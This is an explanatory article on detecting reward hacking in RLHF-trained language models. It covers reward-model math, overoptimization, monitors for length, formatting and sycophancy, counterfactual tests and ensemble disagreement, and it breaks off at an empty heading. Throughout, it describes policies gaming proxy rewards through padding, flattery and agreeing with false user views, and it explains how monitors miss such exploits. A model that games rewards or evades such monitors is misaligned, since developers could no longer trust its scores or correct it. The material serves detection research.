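# Detecting Proxy Exploitation in Learned Reward Models: Specific Exploit Monitors and General Detectors

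## Proxy exploitation and the two kinds of detector

Developers of chat assistants usually finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of answer that get high grades more likely. No program can check whether a letter of condolence or a piece of medical advice is good, so the scorer for such tasks is a neural network. It may be a *learned reward model*, which developers train on human preferences, or an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to score answers, often with a written rubric. The model in training is the *policy*. The scorer's grade is the *proxy reward*, because it stands in for the quality people care about, the *true reward*.

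*Proxy exploitation*, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward without a matching rise in the true reward, for instance by writing longer answers, adding bullet points or flattering the user. Developers can try to detect it in two broad ways. They can build a separate monitor for each feature known to inflate scores, or they can run a general detector meant to pick up any kind of exploitation.

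### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models start from pairs. In the procedure that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, describes, developers collect two answers to the same prompt, ask human raters which they prefer, and fit a network to the choices. The network is typically a pretrained language model with a small scoring head on its last layer. A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices. If $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost, then

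$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points 0.95. Training adjusts the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which is small when the preferred answer leads comfortably and large when it trails.

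This loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so the absolute level of a score means nothing. The raters' reasons do not enter the loss either, so if the preferred answers also happen to be longer, a network that scores by length will lower it too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that, across five public sets of preference labels, a predictor that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. This suggests that a reward model can fit such labels to some extent while learning little about content. It does not prove that the raters chose by surface form, since better answers may well be tidier and fuller.

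The second stage trains the policy against the fitted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, taken over the policy's own answers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the problem's exact solution, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. So if the scorer gives one of two otherwise equal answers a bonus of $b$ points, the ideal policy makes that answer $e^{b/\beta}$ times likelier than the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.3 points multiplies the odds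 by about twenty, so a small quirk in the scorer can have a large effect on the policy.

An LLM judge takes the reward model's place in the same objective. It reads the prompt, the answer and usually a rubric, then returns a score, and it doesn't need to be trained on preference pairs for the task. Its errors therefore come from its earlier training and the wording of the rubric, whereas a reward model's errors come largely from the comparison data. Developers can change a judge by rewriting a prompt, but its biases still directly affect the reward.

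### The score and its parts

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum, and the same sum serves for a reward model:

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $B$ covers everything the scorer systematically rewards or punishes apart from quality, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They define exploitation as the state in which the average of $B$ rises over training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

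Suppose a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. One answer is "Yes, air pressure falls with height, and at 2,000 metres water boils at about 93 °C." A second answer contains the same sentence but opens by praising the question, spreads the explanation under three headings and ends by repeating it. Suppose the true reward is 7 for the first answer and 6.5 for the second, because the padding makes the information harder to find. If the scorer's bias towards length and headings adds 1.5 points to the second answer and nothing to the first, the scores are 7 and 8. Training then pushes the policy towards the worse answer.

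Nobody can measure $B$ in a real judge, whose biases are many and tangled, or observe $r_{\text{true}}$ directly. Wang and colleagues therefore add a known bias to an ordinary judge's score, raising it by 0.5 whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The "clean" score still carries any biases the first judge had. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in eight combinations of task and added bias, and exploitation appeared in six. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it.

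Their definition is also a little strict. It excludes a policy whose answers improve slightly while their padding grows a great deal, because the true reward is still rising. The looser wording, no *matching* rise in the true reward, covers that case, which a developer would probably want to know about.

### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the standard picture of how proxy exploitation unfolds. Human labels were too expensive to track the true reward through many training runs, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" truth instead. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They optimised policies against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling,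 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, flattened, and then fell. That later stage, with the proxy still rising while the true reward stalls or drops, is *overoptimization*. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

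$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ (not the penalty weight above) the speed at which the gain erodes. For best-of-*n* the peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula on data up to *n* = 1,000 and then checked it successfully up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores held up for longer.

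If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the curve would not bend like this. Optimisation would partly select for lucky noise, but the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect the proxy's behaviour on answers unlike its training data. For example, longer answers may have been better within that data, and the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. In the sum above, normally distributed $\varepsilon$ can open a gap between the two curves, but it takes a growing $B$ to make the lower one fall. Noise with a different distribution might also make it fall.

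The KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, because the gold score in these runs depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

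A gold model is convenient in experiments, but it leaves out any gap between its scores and what people want. In real training, developers have to estimate the true reward with human labels or a stronger evaluator. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three frontier judges from different model families. Policies trained against weak judges made large gains that the panel did not confirm, and stronger training judges reduced the discrepancy but did not eliminate it. The choice of reference also mattered, since judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without one preferred the model from before training. If the true reward is this hard to estimate, a detector that looks for signs of exploitation directly becomes attractive.

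### Specific monitors and general detectors

A *specific monitor* checks for one named exploit feature. It may be a few lines of code that count words or bullet points, or a small classifier for flattery, and it raises an alarm when the result crosses a threshold. Whoever builds it has to know the exploit beforehand.

A *general detector* has no such feature built in. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested one of the simplest versions. They gave a language model the task and the answer and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was reward hacking. They did not give it the exploit category or the source dataset.

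Specific and general detectors are best seen as the ends of a range defined by how much the developer must know in advance, and many designs fall in between. In a format perturbation test, for example, a developer strips the bullet points and headings from an answer, keeps the content, and scores it again. A sharp drop means that the score depended heavily on the formatting. The developer needs a list of features to perturb, but does not need to know which of them the policy will exploit, or how. The test will still miss exploits of features not on the list, such as a false tone of certainty.

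Detectors also differ in whether they evaluate a single response or a whole training run. On its own, the padded answer about boiling water is just wordy, and an honest writer could have produced it. Wang and colleagues point out that stylistic exploits in general may read fluently in one answer and become visible only when early and late checkpoints are compared. If 5% of answers open with praise for the question at step 50 and 60% do so at step 500, the run has a problem, even though no single answer shows this.

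A run-level detector usually also needs a criterion for the *onset*, the training step at which exploitation begins. Wang and colleagues track two smoothed curves, the average gap between the biased and the clean score and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. A candidate onset is the first step at which both curves pass their thresholds. They try twelve pairs of thresholds and keep the most frequent result. The onsets range from step 68, for blessing phrases in answers to health questions, to step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task.

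### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a real exploit.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exploit | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean answer | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real exploits, here 80/125, or 64%. *Recall* is the share of real exploits that the detector flags, here 80/100, or 80%. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines the two in the common F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.71 here. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean cases that the detector flags, here 45/900, or 5%. Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision also depends on how common exploits are. The clean row should include *honest failures*, which are poor answers that involve no exploitation,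 because a detector that merely reacts to bad work will wrongly flag them.

All these figures assume a fixed alarm threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that the detector ranks a random exploit above a random clean case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. On cases that mix padded prose with transcripts of coding agents, Quan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.960 for both Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast. At an alarm threshold of 0.5, Gemini flagged 2.2% of clean cases and Grok flagged 9.4%, though Grok's figures leave out one of the six datasets. Pooling datasets can also inflate AUROC, because the score rises when obvious exploits from one dataset rank above obviously clean cases from another.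 Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.962 on the pooled cases but averaged 0.943 across the separate datasets.

The choice between specific monitors and general detectors depends on which kind catches more exploitation at the same false positive rate, how much work its false alarms create, how much computing and human time it needs, and how long it keeps working as the policy changes. Correcting one exploit can itself change the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small Llama model with a length penalty added to the reward. The model's answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, neither of which happened in the runs without the penalty. A length monitor would have detected only the shorter answers.

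## Building a monitor for a known exploit

A word count can show that a policy's answers are getting longer. To tell exploitation from ordinary improvement, a developer also needs to know whether the reward model rewards the extra words and whether they help readers. Research on the known biases of reward models suggests a five-step procedure.

1. Name the feature and fix a way to measure it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length in characters and paragraphing by counting line breaks.
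2. Before training, measure how far the reward model pays for the feature, by scoring answers that have more of it against answers that have less.
3. Record the feature's level in the starting policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts.
4. Measure the feature and the proxy score on the same prompts at regular checkpoints, and raise an alarm when the feature passes a set limit.
5. After an alarm, estimate the true reward, for instance through raters who compare old and new answers without knowing which is which.

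Without the baseline in step 3, a later measurement is hard to interpret. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted an exploit in a set of preference pairs by opening the preferred answer with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. They trained a policy against an ordinary reward model fitted to these pairs, then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. On 92.67% of the prompts, all 50 answers contained the phrase. But they had already fine-tuned the policy on the preferred answers, so it tended to open this way before reinforcement learning began, and the 92.67% alone doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added. The comparison with a second policy, trained against a reward model made less sensitive to the phrase, is better evidence. For that policy, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 19.78% of the prompts.

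### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a policy's reward gain in training comes from longer answers. They trained policies based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model in three settings: web questions with human preference labels (WebGPT), technical questions with labels from upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with automatically generated labels (RLCD). Reward and answer length both rose in all three settings.

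To separate the two, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared average scores within each bin. If training had improved the answers in ways unrelated to length, then answers of 100 to 120 tokens should score higher after training than answers of that length did before. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin $b$, is the non-length reward gain:

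$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

The remaining gain comes from answers moving into longer bins, where scores are higher. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are short before training and only 20 are short afterwards. Short answers average 1.0 before training and 1.1 after, while long answers average 2.0 before and 2.1 after. The overall average rises from 1.2 to 1.9, but the average within each bin rises by only 0.1, so the shift to longer answers accounts for 0.6 of the 0.7-point gain.

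| Setting | Mean tokens, before and after | Reward gain | Gain within length bins | Share due to length | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46.6% | 43.5% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 72.8% | 80.9% |

The last column shows runs that Singhal and colleagues repeated with a KL penalty three times as strong. In the original runs, answers on WebGPT and Stack grew so much that few bins held answers from both before and after training. The stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together. Stack's share may be lower simply because its answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow. The split is also limited as evidence of exploitation, because if longer answers contain more information, it counts the value of that information as an effect of length.

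They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length, $1 - |\text{len}(y)/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target length, and trained a policy on it. Simulated raters, built from prompted language models, preferred this policy's answers to the starting policy's about as often as they preferred answers from a policy trained on the real reward model: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack, and 64% against 63% on RLCD.

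Simulated raters may themselves favour long answers, which would explain some of this. But when Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, the win rates were only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though on WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy. Training for length therefore seems to have changed the content as well. They hypothesise that repetitive filler would move the policy far from its starting point, so the KL penalty pushes it towards fuller descriptions instead. Here, a length alarm would correctly indicate that training was rewarding length, but a quality check might still show that the answers had improved.

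Singhal and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward model's scores depended on length. They sampled eight answers to the same prompt and correlated length with score. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The longer answer had won only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the labelled pairs in those datasets, so a developer who had checked only the labels would have expected a milder bias. The reward models scored the two answers in most training pairs about equally, and where the scores were far apart, rightly or wrongly, the longer answer usually scored higher. A reward model trained to score harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, and training against that model did not lengthen the answers. Developers therefore need to measure the correlation separately for each reward model.

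An LLM judge can favour longer answers because of how its rubric is weighted. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that criteria rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Longer answers tended to meet more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria that rewarded the absence of something. Before training starts, a developer can check how a rubric's weight is split between the two kinds of criteria.

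A correlation summarises the relation between length and score as a straight line, which can mislead. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to track the reward model's scores using only the length of each answer. On dialogue data, the fitted curve rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

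If a reward model has a curve like this, a policy that writes 60-token answers has a strong incentive to lengthen them, while one that writes 300-token answers has little or none. A single slope fitted to all lengths will understate the incentive for the short-answer policy and overstate it for the other. A better method is to plot the average score for each length bin and find where the starting policy's answers fall on the curve. The bend probably isn't at 100 tokens in every reward model, since answers in the WebGPT runs grew to 230.

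Zhao and colleagues also used a test that needs only held-out preference pairs. They split the pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer, then measured the reward model's accuracy on each group. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B was right 80.7% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and 56.9% when they had preferred the shorter one. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second slightly below chance.

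### Counterfactual pairs

All these measurements compare different answers, and a long answer usually differs from a short one in more than length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set in which negative reviews happen to contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos will then appear to penalise negative sentiment, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores.

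A *counterfactual pair* avoids this problem. It consists of two versions of the same answer that differ in one feature only. If $y(1)$ has the feature and $y(0)$ lacks it, the feature's average effect on the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]$$

The counterfactual difference measures how much the score would change if the policy added the feature and changed nothing else. This is much closer to the incentive the policy faces than a correlation, which only shows that high scores and the feature occur together.

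In practice a language model writes the second version, and it rarely changes only what the prompt asks for. Reber and colleagues took a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos, which a reward model had scored at −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to remove the opening vowel, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone comparing only these two versions would conclude that the reward model deducts two points for an opening vowel, although the corrected typos may explain the increase.

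The solution is to rewrite the text twice. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions had clean spelling, so the difference between their scores was correctly zero. Rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice costs roughly $60. The correction assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unrequested change in both directions, and that those changes affect the score independently of the feature. Length is a difficult case because a rewriter that lengthens an answer may also add facts.

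Adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a quite different effect from removing it from answers that have it. A policy that starts to exploit a feature is adding it, so the more useful test for a monitor is to add the feature to answers that lack it.

When Reber and colleagues applied the double rewrite to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than simple comparisons had suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The apparent conflict with Singhal and colleagues may arise because the two studies tested different reward models and asked somewhat different questions. Reber and colleagues used a rewriter to lengthen existing answers, whereas in Singhal and colleagues' runs the policy could add whatever earned a higher score, perhaps examples, caveats or restatements. Length can therefore be a good sign of an exploit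 even if length itself is not what raises the score. If answers grow longer during a run, a small counterfactual effect does not rule out exploitation, and the developer should check what the added text contains.

### Formatting and tone

Formatting is easier to isolate, because a format perturbation test can change it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested several patterns, such as bold text, making 200 pairs for each with the same wording in both versions. They measured how often several preference models chose the version with the pattern. A model unaffected by the pattern would choose that version about 50% of the time.

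| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

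With 200 pairs, chance can move a figure by about seven points either way, so ArmoRM's results for lists and emojis are consistent with no preference, but most of the other results are not. The results also differ between models. An emoji monitor would be well worth running with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but with FsfairX as the reward model, a policy would lose reward by adding emojis.

A small amount of data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a preference dataset, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. When they added examples in which the list version won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of examples favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Policies then amplified these preferences, more strongly when training kept scoring fresh answers from the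 current policy than when it used one fixed batch.

A reward model's preference for lists is a fault only if people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models' choices with human votes on counterfactual pairs made with the double-rewrite method. The pairs cover length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs per feature and three human votes per pair. The paper tests four reward models and three LLM judges on two measures. The *skew rate* is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the *miscalibration rate* is how often its choice differs from the human majority.

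A high preference rate does not always come with high miscalibration. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, yet lists had the lowest miscalibration among the reward models, about 15%, because people liked the lists too. The models chose the longer answer only 60.1% of the time. The reward models were most miscalibrated on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The LLM judges preferred the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

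Based on these results, a developer with time to build only two monitors might do better to watch for jargon and vagueness than for bullet points, though bullet points are much easier to count. The evidence comes from single-turn English questions and artificially exaggerated features, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

A more harmful form of flattery is agreeing with something false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a developer can measure, before training, whether a reward model favors such answers. For each prompt in which the user holds a mistaken view, the researchers sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all of them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for a significant portion of these prompts. Because the method gives a score gap for each prompt, a monitor can focus on the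 prompts where the reward model favors agreement.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often a reward model that had the right answer switches to a wrong one when the user suggests it. The rate can depend heavily on the questions. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from AllenAI had a rate of 75.6% on multiple-choice mathematics problems and 26.5% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which is the same size, had rates of 25.2% and 19.5%. A developer should therefore draw the test questions from the same kinds of task as the training prompts.

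### A length monitor in use

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 500 fixed prompts. The starting policy's answers average 200 tokens in length and 2.0 in proxy score. The standard deviation of answer length is 100 tokens, but averaging over 500 answers brings the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints down to about 6 tokens. The developer sets the alarm at an average of 240 tokens. An increase of 40 tokens is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the limit reflects how much growth the developer will accept without investigating.

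At step 300, the average answer length has risen 40% to 280 tokens, and the proxy score has reached 3.0. The alarm has gone off, and the developer now wants to know how much of the one-point increase in the score could have come from padding alone.

A language model lengthens each of the starting policy's 500 answers by 40%, restating the content without adding facts. It then cuts the padded versions back to their original length. The padded versions score 2.7 on average and the shortened ones 2.1, so padding raises the score by 0.6 points when the content is fixed. Comparing the padded versions with the original answers would have given 0.7, because the language model also tidied the prose slightly.

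This shows that padding could have produced 0.6 of the 1.0 points gained. It does not show that the policy did pad, so 500 blind comparisons between old and new answers follow. The margin of error is about four points either way. The reading depends on both results:

| Value of padding | Raters prefer the new answer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 51% | The policy is exploiting length. |
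| 0.1 points | 64% | The answers became longer because they became better. |
| 0.6 points | 64% | The answers improved, but the reward model still pays for padding, so the exploit may grow later. |
| 0.1 points | 51% | Something other than plain padding raised the score, and the developer should read the added text. |

Raters may themselves be biased toward long answers. The developer can partly control for this by looking separately at pairs where the old and new answers are similar in length.

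### False alarms and missed exploits

The second row of the table is a false alarm. The feature rose because the answers improved, and a monitor that only counts tokens cannot distinguish this from exploitation. Such false alarms are likely to be common when monitoring length. Zhao and colleagues point out that people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. A policy whose answers start out too short should therefore produce longer ones. Separate baselines for different kinds of prompt help, since growth from 20 to 80 tokens is more suspicious in answers to yes-or-no questions than in explanations.

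A monitor can also miss an exploit by measuring the feature too crudely. One that searches for "Yes, you are right." will miss a policy that has learned to write "What a perceptive question". Bharadwaj and colleagues used a yes-or-no flag for list formatting in their analysis of training data. A monitor using such a flag would detect whether an answer contains a list but not additional or longer lists, so a policy could go from three bullet points to thirty unnoticed. Averages can hide an exploit too, for instance when answers to easy questions double in length while answers to hard ones shrink.

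Rare features are hard to measure in small samples. Zhang and colleagues found bold text in fewer than 2% of the responses in their preference data, so a training batch might contain none, and correlations computed from a single batch were unstable. A monitor has the same problem. If 1% of answers contain bold text, a sample of 500 will have about five, and a rise to ten could easily be luck. A rise from 100 to 200 in a sample of 10,000 is much less likely to be luck.

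Some features, such as vagueness, can't easily be counted, so the developer will probably need a language model to label answers for them. Counterfactual pairs can test this labeller or any other monitor. The monitor should flag the version with the added feature but not the plain version, so a few hundred pairs give an estimate of recall and the false positive rate before training begins. The estimate may be slightly optimistic, because the vagueness a rewriter adds can be more obvious than the vagueness a policy would produce.

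If the developer corrects a bias in the reward model, the monitor usually needs to change as well. OffsetBias in the table above is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Reber and colleagues also tested the retrained model and found that its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity. Balancing the RLCD preference data by length reduced the correlation between length and score only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. After a correction, the developer should therefore measure again how much each feature on the list affects the score, including features that were harmless before.

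A correction can also penalise a feature too heavily. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. Disagreement with human judgements decreased for jargon, vagueness and length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so reducing these preferences moved the models further from human judgement. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues in which two common length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. A policy trained against a reward model corrected this way may learn to leave out detail that people want, so its length monitor needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

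## General detectors that use the models' internal signals

A specific monitor misses any exploit not on the developer's list. A developer can instead compare the trained policy with one known to behave acceptably and flag large differences. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned this idea into a test for detectors.

The experiments used simulated control problems, not language models. In one, the policy drove a car that had to merge onto a motorway. The true reward depended on everyone's journey time, while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged as intended, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast and left the cars behind stuck. The detector received a trusted policy and an unknown one, and had to score how anomalous the unknown policy was.

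The baseline detectors measured how far apart the two policies' action probabilities were, for example with the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_a \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}}$$

This distance is 0 when the two policies choose each action at the same rate and 1 when they never choose the same action. If the trusted policy merges 90% of the time and waits 10%, and the unknown policy does the reverse, the distance is 0.63. The baselines' accuracy varied between problems, and none was best on all of them.

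Such a distance also grows when a policy improves. For a language model, the closest equivalent is the KL divergence from the reference model, which rises in any run that changes the policy much. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score peaked at a divergence that depended on the reward model, so setting a KL alarm would require knowing where the peak lies. Later detectors use internal signals that should respond more to exploitation than to improvement.

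### Disagreement between reward models

A developer can train several reward models on the same preference data and flag answers on which their scores differ. Because the absolute level of a score means nothing, each model's score should first be expressed relative to its own score for a reference answer to the same prompt. With $k$ models and an average score $\bar r$, the disagreement is the variance

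$$s^2(x,y) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The training loss keeps the reward models' scores similar on answers like those in the preference data. On unfamiliar answers, their scores can differ because the models started from different weights or were trained on the data in a different order. If a policy exploits a quirk in one model, that model will score the policy's answers highly and the others probably won't.

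This only works for errors that the models do not share. Suppose each score is $r_i = r_{\text{true}} + B + b_i$, where $B$ is a bias common to all the models and $b_i$ is model $i$'s own error. Both $r_{\text{true}}$ and $B$ cancel out of the variance, as the invented scores below illustrate.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an odd phrase that one model overrates | 3.1, 0.2, −0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
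| Contains a padded list that all five overrate | 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The padded list earns more reward and produces almost no disagreement, so training will favour it and the detector will miss it.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with about equal accuracy on ordinary preference pairs could give very different rewards once a policy had moved away from that data. Using an ensemble of reward models as the training reward reduced overoptimization. It helped more when the members differed in the random seeds for both pretraining and preference training than when they differed only in the seed for preference training. But some exploits remained because every member rewarded them. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote more lists, and policies trained to summarise wrote longer summaries that copied more of the source.

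Models trained on the same labels tend to learn the same shortcuts. Using models from different developers may help, though not for every feature. The four preference models that Zhang and colleagues tested differed widely on emojis, but all four favoured bold text. Checking for disagreement among them could reveal an emoji exploit but would probably miss one based on bold text.

LLM judges may share errors too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classifies the errors in 53,447 cases where a training judge credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made nearly the same mix of errors. The most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was crediting an answer that met only one of two requirements. A second judge with the same weaknesses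 adds less protection than one would expect from its separate score, though comparing the two judges could still catch some exploits because they did not necessarily fail on the same answers.

Researchers have mostly tested ensembles as training rewards, although the paper that introduced the Evaluator Stress Test, which rescores altered answers, includes ensemble disagreement as a baseline detector. Training results give some indirect evidence about disagreement as a signal. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained policies against three ensemble rewards: the mean score, the mean minus a variance penalty, and the lowest score. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on InfoRM, the paper's own reward model. The table gives InfoRM's lead on a set of helpfulness prompts, measured as the percentage of comparisons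 won minus the percentage lost, so a smaller lead means a better ensemble.

| Policy | Lead over mean | Lead over mean minus variance | Lead over lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 33.9 | 33.1 | 26.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.0 | 17.1 | 14.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 30.1 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 25.3 | 28.6 |

If variance marked exploitation well, subtracting it should have produced better policies. It made little difference for the Llama models, and the Mistral and Qwen policies did worse than with the plain mean. This does not settle how well disagreement would work as an alarm, because the result could also be explained by a badly chosen penalty weight or by the penalty discouraging good but unusual answers.

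An alarm based on disagreement between reward models can go off on an honest answer to an unfamiliar question because the models' training data contained few questions like it. To allow for this, a developer can measure how much the models disagree on the starting policy's answers to the same prompts and set the alarm's threshold separately for each kind of prompt.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

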